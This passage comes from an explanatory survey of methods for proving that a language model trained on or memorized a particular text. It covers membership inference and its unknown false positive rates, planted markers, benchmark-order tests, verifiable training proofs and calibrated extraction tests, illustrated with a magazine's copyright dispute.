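Researchers had often treated a successful membership test as a sign that the model could also output the text. Hayes and colleagues checked this on the 140-million-parameter model after one epoch. Of the 1,000 samples that LiRA scored as most likely to be members, 713 were members and 287 were not. A random selection would have contained about 500 members, so even the highest scores raised the odds of membership only by a factor of about 2.5.

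They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and measured the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. None of the 713 members had a meaningful chance of being reproduced. The easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of appearing at least once, or a probability of roughly one in 100,000 per attempt. They found no correlation between how easily the test identified a sample and how easy it was to extract.

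A text can be present in a model's training data without being extractable. Training on the text can change the model's loss on it enough for a statistical test to detect, without making the model able to recite it in practice. A positive membership test therefore doesn't show that the model will reproduce a publisher's articles.

Without a matched comparison, the experiment cannot rule out that the model memorized some of these samples. It also used a small model that saw each document once. Larger models memorize more, so the texts that are easiest to identify and the texts that are easiest to extract may overlap more in a commercial model.

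### The unknown false positive rate

Suppose the magazine runs a test on a commercial model and gets a positive result. To convince a court, the magazine must show how often the test would be positive if the developer had not used the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this rate cannot be established for a production model.

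They begin by stating exactly what the error rate means. Imagine that the developer has collected the article x along with everything else and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it. Let D₀ be the data without x, let T(f, x) be the test's score for x on a model f, and let S be the set of scores that count as positive. The false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D₀.

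The probability is over the randomness of training, so estimating it directly would require training many models without the article. An outsider cannot do this without knowing the data and the training procedure, and even someone who knew both could not afford to retrain a large commercial model many times.

The false positive rate for a text x is how often the test would be positive across models trained without x. Auditors usually estimate it by running the test on other texts that a single model was not trained on and counting the positives. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the estimate differs from the true rate. Suppose a model that was not trained on x gives it a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on chance events in training, but always gives other unseen texts a loss of 1. A test that is positive when the loss is below 0.5 has a false positive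 rate of 50 percent for x, but the estimate from the other texts would be zero.

This problem would disappear if x were a random draw from a group of comparable texts and the model's training did not depend on which one was drawn. The auditor could then rank x among the others, and a text the model was not trained on would land in the top 1 percent only 1 percent of the time. Random strings planted in advance can meet these conditions, but an ordinary article rarely does. If the auditor compares x with texts published after the training cutoff, the dates differ again. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them provides no evidence about older articles, and official cutoff dates are often imprecise. The developer may also have last crawled the website a year before the cutoff, in which case the texts published just before the cutoff were not in the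 training data either.

Another possible test compares how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. The model might predict the published version better without having trained on it, because final versions tend to be more polished. Publication also changes what other web pages contain. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". If a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its corpus but keeps the encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages, the model will still predict the text with "Harry Potter" better than the same text with "Leo Osborne", and the test will wrongly indicate that the books were in the data.

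The argument shows that the false positive rate is unknown, not that it is high. A test could be quite accurate on a commercial model even if nobody outside the developer could prove it. This uncertainty is still a serious problem for an accuser, because the developer can always say that the article is a false positive. A cooperative developer could supply documents that it had randomly held out of training, which would make a much better comparison group. But a developer willing to do that could search its corpus for the article instead.

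### Pooling evidence from many texts

One response, which Maini and colleagues call dataset inference, is to test many texts together, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. This suits authors and publishers, who usually care about a whole book or archive. The author provides a suspect set of texts that the developer may have used and a private validation set of comparable texts that the developer could not have seen. A trusted third party computes 52 membership scores for every text. It uses part of each set to fit a linear model that combines the scores to best separate the two sets. It then applies the model to the remaining texts and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets' average combined scores differ.

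Maini and colleagues tested this method on a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters and 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 texts from each set. It distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 cases, with p-values below 0.001 in 19 of them. When they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts as a control, no p-value was below 0.58. Their cutoff of 0.1 is stricter than the same cutoff would be for a single run, because it applies to ten runs combined. The formula they used, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), gives less than 0.1 only if the individual p-values are around 0.01 or lower. However, they tried six ways of preparing the scores, and three produced false positives on the controls. They chose one of the other three.

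The result is strong evidence that pooling works when the two sets are alike, but most authors could not provide sets nearly as well matched as the Pile's training and held-out texts. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts for the validation set, but their experiments do not test this, and Zhang and colleagues criticize exactly this use of drafts. Pooling could even make the problem worse, because the linear model can pick up any consistent difference between the sets, and with a thousand texts it can detect a very small one. If final versions are slightly more polished than drafts, the p-value could be tiny even though the developer used neither.

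Niu and colleagues try to get more specific answers from the same kind of evidence. They split each document into chunks and combine several scores for each chunk, using weights fitted on documents whose membership they know. They then merge the chunks into a document score in a way that lets a few very member-like passages outweigh many uninformative ones. Finally, they rank the document against n calibration documents that the model is known not to have trained on:

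p = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A document that scores higher than all 99 calibration documents gets a p-value of 0.01. One procedure uses these scores to test whether a whole collection differs from the non-members, and another uses them to pick out individual documents while limiting the expected share of false positives among them.

In an experiment on scientific papers from the Pile with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the first procedure flagged about 75 percent of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100 when half the papers in each collection were members. The second, set to allow at most 10 percent false accusations on average, found fewer than 10 percent of the members. Even when every paper was a member, it found only 11 to 13 percent. A journal publisher could therefore learn that a model had probably trained on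 its archive, but not identify most of the articles used.

Fine-tuning data was easier to identify. For a model fine-tuned with two passes over 89,732 medical questions and answers, the procedure found about 75 percent of the members when half the candidates were members, with the same limit on false accusations.

Niu and colleagues prove that their error rates hold if the calibration documents and the disputed non-members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of scores. The ranking therefore avoids the problem of a text with an erratic loss, provided that the disputed text is like the others. Niu and colleagues also prove that if the real distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, the error rate rises by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, a test with a nominal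 false positive rate of 1 percent could have a real rate as high as 11 percent.

This answer to Zhang and colleagues is useful because it specifies exactly which assumption must hold and how much a violation could weaken the result, but it gives no way to find δ for a commercial model. The study's own data show that the choice of calibration documents matters. When the medical calibration set contained too many long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10 percent limit in collections where only a tenth of the records were members. In another case study, on books, the candidate members were published by 2021 and the non-members in 2023, the same kind of date difference that produced the misleading scores on Wikipedia.

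### Correcting for the difference between the groups

Cebere and colleagues accept that members and non-members will differ and try to correct for the difference. They start with known members and known non-members of a finished model's training data, and train a separate classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that x is a member given only its text. If π(x) is 0.99, a membership test that labels x a member adds little information, because the text alone was enough to guess that. If π(x) is 0.5, a correct answer must come from the model or from luck.

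One version of their method keeps each correct answer with a probability of at most

min(π(x), 1 − π(x)) / max(π(x), 1 − π(x)).

The test can keep every correct answer where π(x) is 0.5, a quarter of them where it is 0.8, and about 1 percent where it is 0.99. If it still has more correct answers than expected by chance, the model must be revealing something about its training data. The method expresses this as a lower bound on μ, which is zero if the model reveals nothing and grows as members become easier to distinguish from non-members.

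The method was tested on a small GPT-2 model during repeated fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with machine-generated passages as non-members. Without the correction, the estimate of μ was 0.725 after 37 epochs and 1.856 after 150. With it, the estimates fell to about 0.17–0.21 and 0.67–0.76. Much of the apparent leakage therefore came from the difference between real and generated text, but some leakage remained after the correction and grew with training. For the Enron and spam emails, the corrected bound was zero because the two groups had too little in common to support any conclusion.

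The correction depends on how accurate the estimate of π(x) is. If the classifier misses a difference that the membership test can exploit, the method will wrongly attribute that difference to the model. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so that critics can try to build a better one. This seems sensible, although a critic's failure to do so would not prove that the original was accurate.

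The bigger limitation for the magazine is that this method needs texts whose membership is already known. It measures how much the model reveals about those texts, which could help a regulator check a company's privacy claims without access to the training process. It cannot determine whether the hiking article was in the data, because the article's membership is in dispute.

### Rewritten training data

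All these methods assume that the developer trained on the text in roughly its original form. A developer that expects a lawsuit might have a language model rewrite its data first. Ertan and colleagues study this as a dispute between a prosecutor who can query the model, an accused developer who may have rewritten the text, and a judge who cannot see the training data. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for three epochs on five kinds of text, in either the original wording or a rewrite that kept the meaning. They then ran eight membership tests, always querying the model with the original wording.

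The first experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.69 for the original texts and between 0.56 and 0.60 for the rewritten ones. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the average share of members found fell from 4–6 percent to 2–3 percent. The strongest test, which compares the target's loss with another model's, also lost much of its accuracy, with its AUC on general web text falling from 0.916 to 0.681.

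The models still seem to have learned from the rewritten texts. Language-model judges scored the models' answers to questions about the material at 52.8 on average, compared with 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 before any fine-tuning. The developer could therefore make the tests less reliable and still benefit from the data.

Even after rewriting, the AUC remained between 0.7 and 0.8 when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. They argue that this is still not good enough for court, because rewriting shifts the scores and a judge would not know where to set the threshold. The experiments covered only fine-tuned models, so they do not show how much rewriting would matter for text used once in pretraining, where the tests often find little signal even without rewriting.

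Small changes can also matter in the opposite situation, when the developer trained on the original and the auditor has only an altered copy. Duan and colleagues replaced between one and 25 tokens of known training texts with random tokens, and the loss test labeled none of the altered texts as members, even at a threshold that would mislabel 10 percent of ordinary non-members. Random tokens are hard to predict in any context, so this change is harsher than an editor's revision, but the result shows how closely the loss test depends on exact wording.

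If the developer trained only on a paraphrase of the hiking article, a negative test result is correct under an exact-match rule and is a false negative only if a paraphrase counts as the same item.

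## Proving presence with planted markers and training records

The hiking magazine could not determine through membership inference whether the developer had used its article, mainly because nobody knows how a model trained without the article would have scored it. The magazine could have avoided this problem by planting a marker before publication, such as a random nine-digit number hidden in the web page. A model that never trained on the page would be no more likely to favor that number than any other, so the magazine would know how such a model behaves without training one. Cebere and colleagues compare audits that randomize the training data to randomized controlled trials. They compare audits that don't randomize it to observational studies, in which the groups may differ for other reasons.

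### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues recommend a rank test as one alternative to ordinary membership inference. The owner draws a string x at random from a set X, puts it in a document and publishes the document. Later, the owner measures a model's loss on every string in X and sorts them from lowest to highest. The test is positive if x is among the first k. If the model did not train on x, then

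FPR ≤ k/|X|,

where |X| is the number of strings in the set. For any fixed model, at most k strings can be among the first k, so a string drawn uniformly and independently of the model is one of them with a probability of at most k/|X|. This is true of every model that training could have produced, so it is also true on average over the randomness of training.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, including those with leading zeros. If the magazine's number ranks in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. The magazine needs no information about the corpus or the training procedure. It can also save computation by ranking its number against a random sample, but the sample size limits the strength of the evidence. Ranking above 999 random alternatives gives a p-value of one in a thousand.

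The bound fails if the owner did not draw the string uniformly. Serial numbers and codes that contain a date are unsuitable because any model may predict some of them better than others. An owner who chooses the string after the model's release could search for one with a low loss, so it would be sensible to deposit the string with a third party before publication.

The bound also fails if the string reaches the model by another route, such as when the developer trains on pages where readers quote it but not on the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in a hidden part of the page's code, where only a crawler is likely to read it. Another website could still copy the code along with the article. The magazine could partly solve this by putting one number in its paywalled page and different numbers in the reprints it licenses. A positive result for the paywalled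 number would then show that the text came from that page, though perhaps through a subscriber who copied it elsewhere.

The bound applies to a single test. If the magazine plants 100 numbers and reports only the one with the best rank, the chance of a false accusation can be up to 100 times as high.

### How many repetitions a marker needs

The bound limits false positives but does not say how often the test detects a marker that was in the data. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea with text. They generated nonsense passages, inserted them into 7,500 public-domain books, and had a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. Existing membership tests were close to useless on books without traps, with AUCs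 of 0.51 and 0.52. The best test for the traps themselves, which compares the model's loss with another model's, had these AUCs:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even an AUC of 0.748 is weak evidence about any one book. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. Less predictable traps worked better, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the least predictable and 0.65 for the most predictable.

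An online publisher could spread copies of a trap over many articles and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a crawler of the kind used to build public web collections picked up a trap from an invisible page element. But a developer that deletes repeated passages would delete the traps too. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a trap, which a search for exact repeats would miss.

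Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, put the same random string in many documents. They compare the model's loss on that string with its losses on other random strings and report the difference as a number of standard deviations. In experiments with small models, longer strings gave stronger results because an average over more tokens varies less. Marking more than about 200 documents added little. The results got weaker as the training set grew, but stayed strong if the model grew too.

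They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes are random-looking strings that programs compute from files, and some recur in code and error messages. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a false positive rate below 5 percent. One 128-character hash was 10 standard deviations from the average after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a strong result. Two long, frequent hashes gave weak results because most of their copies were in a single document. A publisher should therefore spread 100 copies of a long marker across 100 articles rather than put them all in one.

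The two studies give very different numbers partly because BLOOM has over 100 times as many parameters as the model with the traps and trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Neither number transfers directly to a commercial model, which may be both large and trained on many trillions of tokens.

Wei and colleagues also tested a marker that is harder to see, replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, chosen at random for each word. This worked about as well as a random string of 20 characters, but a developer could reverse the substitution. It also became weaker when several owners used it, because the model had then been trained on many of the odd spellings.

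Another method watermarks text by having a language model rewrite it with a slight preference for words from a secret random list. A model trained on the rewritten text learns the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect this preference when as little as 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. One publisher's text could realistically make up that share of a fine-tuning dataset, but hardly any publisher supplies 5 percent of a pretraining corpus.

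### Random strings already in the data

The hashes in BLOOM's data suggest a way to test whether a model trained on documents that nobody marked. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) look for hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and similar strings in a suspect dataset. For each one, they generate 127 new strings in the same format that were just as likely to have appeared in its place. A classifier combines several membership scores to rank each real string among its alternatives. If the model did not train on the dataset, the ranks should be evenly distributed, and a statistical test checks whether they are.

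With 100 identifiers per dataset, the p-value was below 0.01 in all 31 comparisons that used training data from four open models, and above 0.06 in all seven that used held-out data. Seven controls are too few to measure a 1 percent error rate, so the main reason to trust that rate is that the strings were generated randomly.

The test has to pool scores across identifiers because the loss on a single identifier can be a weak signal. For the largest model, that loss distinguished real strings from generated ones with an AUC of 0.718 on GitHub code and 0.503, close to chance, on StackExchange posts. The combined test on the StackExchange posts still gave a p-value of 0.0001.

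The generated strings have to match the real ones exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately switched upper and lower case in the generated strings, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴ for data the model had never seen. The method also needs data with enough identifiers. The researchers found 13,182 in the GitHub part of one training corpus, 85 in Wikipedia and one in a collection of old books, so the method could help a software company much more than a novelist.

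For a set of school mathematics problems without such strings, the researchers created alternatives by changing the numbers in each problem. This method detected problems used in fine-tuning, but the evidence is weaker because people who write problems don't choose numbers at random. A model might assign a higher probability to "48 friends" than to "46 friends" without having been trained on the problem.

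### The published order of a benchmark

If a benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, the order of the questions is an unintended random marker. A model that did not train on the published file should assign that order no higher probability, on average, than any other order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to test whether a benchmark was in the training data.

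The simplest version compares the probability of the whole file with its probability after m random shuffles. Its p-value can never be lower than 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into about 50 groups of consecutive questions. For each group i, they calculate

sᵢ = log q(published order) − average of log q(shuffled order),

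and use a t-test to check whether the average of the sᵢ is above zero.

"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" tried its detection test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment, benchmarks became detectable at around four copies.

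Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline given that they ran dozens of tests. By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every 7-billion-parameter model it examined except the base version of Gemma.

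These results depend on the assumption that the published order was random. Many benchmarks are not shuffled. Some number their questions or group similar ones together, which makes the published order easier for any model to predict. When Oren and colleagues applied their method to two models that could not have trained on MMLU, a collection of 57 subject tests, it flagged 14 of the tests. They left those 14 out, but acknowledge that the result for the rest is no longer a proof. The test did not flag base Gemma, which is some reassurance about *MEGAVERSE*, since an order that is easy for any model to predict should have triggered the test for that model too.

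The test also detects only copies that preserve the order. A developer could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

### Searching an open corpus

An auditor can run all these tests without the developer's help if the model's probabilities are available, but commercial services often restrict them. The tests are unnecessary when a developer publishes its corpus. OLMoTrace, the search tool that Liu and colleagues built for the Allen Institute's models, searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds to find the matches for a response of about 450 tokens.

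The search is fast because an index built in advance lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a passage, the program looks up where the passage would fall in this list. The longest match must start at one of the two neighboring entries, so one lookup is enough.

A match shows that the words are in the published corpus, even if they occur only once. But the search finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven tokens, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first much less often than a competing method did. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that also occurred in many other files.

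An auditor also has to trust that the published corpus is complete and is the one the developer used. A dishonest developer could leave a disputed collection out of the published version.

### Proving which data produced a model

A proof of training data is meant to remove the need for that trust. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed protocols for this in 2023, in which the developer has to show that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights, preferably without revealing either.

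*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a developer could prove which data it used for fine-tuning. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from every training example and the starting weights. Changing any example would change the code, so the developer cannot swap the data later. For each training step, the developer provides a zero-knowledge proof that the batch came from the committed data and that the update followed the agreed procedure. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The protocol combines these proofs into one short proof for the whole run.

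The proof does not cover the data used to train the starting weights. If the hiking article was in the pretraining corpus, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning would not include it. *ZKPROV* (2025) instead links a model's answer to a dataset that an authority has approved. Without seeing the dataset, a user can check that the answer came from a model trained on it.

The main obstacle to proving a full training run is the amount of computation required. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), several earlier methods work only for tiny models. The paper proposes checking a random sample of the training process. The method is meant to prove either that a developer used certain data or that it did not. More checks give more certainty, but sampling is best at catching widespread fraud. If a developer falsified 1 percent of its training steps, 300 random checks would find at least one false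 step about 95 percent of the time. If it falsified one step in a million, the same number of checks would almost certainly miss the fraud, and another part of the protocol would have to expose it.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses some texts. The developer then proves the committed model's loss on those texts, without having to prove the training process. For the operations the paper's benchmark covers, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

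This could supply the losses that a rank test needs when the weights are secret, though it does not show what the model trained on. The magazine could request proofs for its planted number and 999 alternatives, which would take about a day and a half at 131 seconds each. It would still need assurance that the committed model is the one the company sells.

A complete and verified training record could also show that an item was absent, which no marker can do, because a marker may leave no measurable trace even if the model trained on it. This requires the developer to keep suitable records and agree to produce proofs. Even then, if the developer trained on a paraphrase of the hiking article, the original might not appear in the record.

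Markers and training records can show that the articles were in the training data, but not that the model memorized the articles themselves or that the articles changed its advice to hikers. Planted markers also work only for text published after the owner starts adding them. If the magazine starts today, it can test models trained on later crawls, but it can't use markers to test whether an existing model was trained on the articles it has already published.

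## Showing that a model has memorized a text

The hiking magazine can still test whether an existing model has memorized its old articles, even though it planted no markers in them. A positive result would show that some version of an article was in the training data and that the model retained the article's wording.

### Testing whether a model continues a text

In the standard extraction test, the auditor splits 100 tokens of a text in half, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix). In the usual version, the model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and the result is positive only if all 50 tokens match. Cooper and colleagues note that AI companies publish results from this test when they release models.

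A model that fails the greedy test on a passage may still have memorized it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B failed the test on one passage because its most probable continuation differed slightly from the novel. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. When the model picked each token this way from the 40 most probable, it had a 14.31 percent chance of producing the exact suffix.

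An auditor who can see the token probabilities does not have to generate anything to find this number. A single pass through the passage gives the probability p of the whole suffix. If each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the *Gatsby* passage, this is about 79 percent after 10 attempts and 95 percent after 20. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

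n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. A suffix with a probability of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about 3 million.

### Near misses and partial memorization

Requiring an exact match also excludes continuations that differ from the original by a comma or a single word. An auditor can include these by choosing a tolerance, such as five token edits, and adding the probabilities of all continuations within that tolerance. For the *Gatsby* passage, just three such continuations have a combined probability of 0.36.

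The probability that a model produces a near-verbatim copy of a suffix is a sum over too many continuations to compute in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two places. Random sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* instead uses beam search, which extends many continuations at once and keeps only the most probable, such as the top 20, after each token. The probabilities of the final continuations that fall within the tolerance add up to a lower bound on the sum, and finding them takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, this method raised the share of Wikipedia sequences that counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. In some cases the model had no chance of producing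 the exact suffix but a more than 85 percent chance of producing a close copy.

Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure partial memorization by counting how many tokens of a suffix are not the model's first choice, given the true text up to that point. In their example, the model is given the first six digits of a nine-digit ID number. Greedy decoding gets the seventh digit wrong and fails to produce the number, but if someone corrects that one digit, the model completes the rest.

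To find the missing tokens, their extraction method favors, at each step, the token whose probability is unusually high in the target model compared with a second model, such as a smaller one from the same family. It recovered some 10-token suffixes in which the target model had ranked one or two tokens too low.

The number of corrections alone is weak evidence of memorization, because a fluent model also ranks many tokens first in prose that wasn't in its training data. The second model helps separate recall from good guessing, since both models should be able to guess an ordinary word. It is an imperfect control because a larger model may be better at guessing.

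### Output without memorization

A model can reproduce a text without having memorized it, as when a user asks it to repeat a sentence. Cooper and colleagues tested this on a version of OLMo 2 32B that follows instructions. The model repeated word for word 70.1 percent of 3,000 openings of Wikipedia articles from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 openings from newer articles. An auditor who had tested only the training data could have wrongly reported a 70 percent extraction rate.

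Researchers noticed this problem when they first extracted training data from language models, and they avoided it by using only short prefixes, but this does not exclude every case. A model that has just produced "I love you. I love you." will probably keep repeating the sentence whether or not the sequence was in its training data.

A more serious proposal, from 2024, counts a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and makes the model produce it. Its developers demonstrated it on famous quotations. Cooper and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B. They loosened the success condition because many prompts that the original software accepted did not produce the text. The search found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token statement that the basketball player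 Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. That prompt contained several words of Brunson's statement. The test therefore cannot show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

### Setting the threshold

A matched comparison solves this problem, and Cooper and colleagues turn it into a procedure with a known error rate. It has four steps:

1. Fix the model, the way of choosing prompts and the way of scoring a text before looking at any results.
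2. Collect N control texts that the model never saw, choosing them in the same way as the texts under test.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate α, score all the controls, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down. The K-th highest control score is the threshold, and a text counts as memorized only if it scores higher.

With 5,000 controls and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, K is 5. A text that was not in the training data but is otherwise like the controls has a 5/5,001 chance, just under 0.1 percent, of ranking in the top five, as in the ranking that Niu and colleagues used for membership. The procedure works for any model and any kind of score.

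The procedure needs no rule against prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. Such prompts raise the scores of the controls as much as those of the training texts, so the threshold also rises and no text passes.

The guaranteed false positive rate of 0.1 percent is an average over all the sets of controls that the auditor might have drawn. For any one set of 5,000, the true rate will usually be between 0.03 and 0.2 percent. The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 passages that the model never saw should expect about five false positives.

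### The Wikipedia test

Cooper and colleagues applied this method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each test used a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
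|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive rate from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a false positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54 percent of the 10-token suffixes from the training data. The false positive rate on unseen control text was 1.84 percent, so predictability explains about a quarter of the apparent memorization. At 50 tokens, the false positive rate of 0.04 percent comes from a single control that contained text from before the cutoff, so predictability may explain even less of the result than this rate suggests.

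Longer suffixes give stronger evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduces them less often. Ten tokens of ordinary prose can be so predictable that the model must reproduce them with a probability above 95 percent for the passage to stand out from the controls. For 50 tokens, a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough. With these thresholds, the 50-token test identifies more than twice as much memorization as the 10-token test.

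The results also illustrate how little of the training data leaves strong evidence in the model. All 5,000 passages were in the training data, but only a few percent passed the stricter test. The share that passes depends on the threshold and the model. In a version of the experiment that sampled randomly from all tokens, with a false positive rate of about 1 percent, the 50-token figure was 7.62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.38 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

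### Four books and their later counterparts

Publishers are often more interested in how much of one particular book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues tested four books with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on a collection of pirated books called Books3. They paired each book with one that the same author published after the model's training data ends. In the Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins pairs, both books are from the same series.

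The researchers divided each book into many overlapping passages and computed the probability the model assigns to each passage's 50-token suffix given its prefix. They set the threshold at the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. They then calculated the share of the older book's text that falls within at least one suffix above the threshold.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share memorized | Share with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
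|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

Thresholds this low still correspond to fairly high probabilities for each token. A 50-token suffix has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if the model gives every token a probability of 0.38. Such a model guesses much better than one would expect for an unfamiliar thriller, but it is far from being able to recite the passage.

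These results do not provide a false positive rate, because the newer book is not a random sample from a larger group of texts and its overlapping passages are not independent of each other. The threshold is the highest score that the author's unseen prose reached. Raising it by a factor of 100,000 reduces the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that passes from 68.5 to 55.6 percent, so most of the result does not depend on the exact threshold.

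### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 percent confidence. At a thousand attempts per second, this would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for texts that meet two conditions:

- The text's score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
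- A fixed procedure produces the text within a realistic number n of attempts, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

As an illustration, the paper uses 100,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance of producing a suffix at least once. For word-for-word extraction, the model then has to give each token in the suffix a probability of about 0.81 on average, instead of 0.38. Within that budget, a determined user could extract only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 percent if up to five token edits are allowed, although the model retains 68.5 percent.

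How much text can realistically be extracted also depends on the method. Beam search recovered exact text covering 10.4 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, using about as much computation as 20 random samples per passage. Random sampling would probably not have produced some of this text, covering 1.8 percent of the book, in 100,000 attempts. A better search method could therefore make more text extractable from the same model.

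Failure to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data, as in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, but only one of its passages passed the test. The model may have kept no measurable trace of the rest, or it may have memorized wording that the prefixes did not elicit. The matched comparison limits how often an auditor wrongly claims memorization, but not how often the auditor misses it.

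### How far to trust the controls

The Wikipedia controls are all newer than the passages under test, the same difference that inflated the scores in earlier studies of membership inference. If this age difference makes the controls score too low, the threshold will also be too low, and the actual false positive rate will be higher than the stated one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some such difference can remain no matter how carefully an auditor chooses the controls.

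The objection that Zhang and colleagues illustrated with Harry Potter applies to these books, since the model's training data probably contained many reviews and plot summaries of *The Da Vinci Code* and none of *The Secret of Secrets*. This difference is a reason to doubt the evidence from a passage just above the threshold, but it is a poor explanation for passages the model can reproduce within 100,000 attempts, because a plot summary does not supply 50 consecutive tokens of a novel.

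Cooper and colleagues suggest reporting how many powers of ten each passage is above the threshold. This would let a court give more weight to a passage that exceeds it by a factor of a billion than to one that barely passes.

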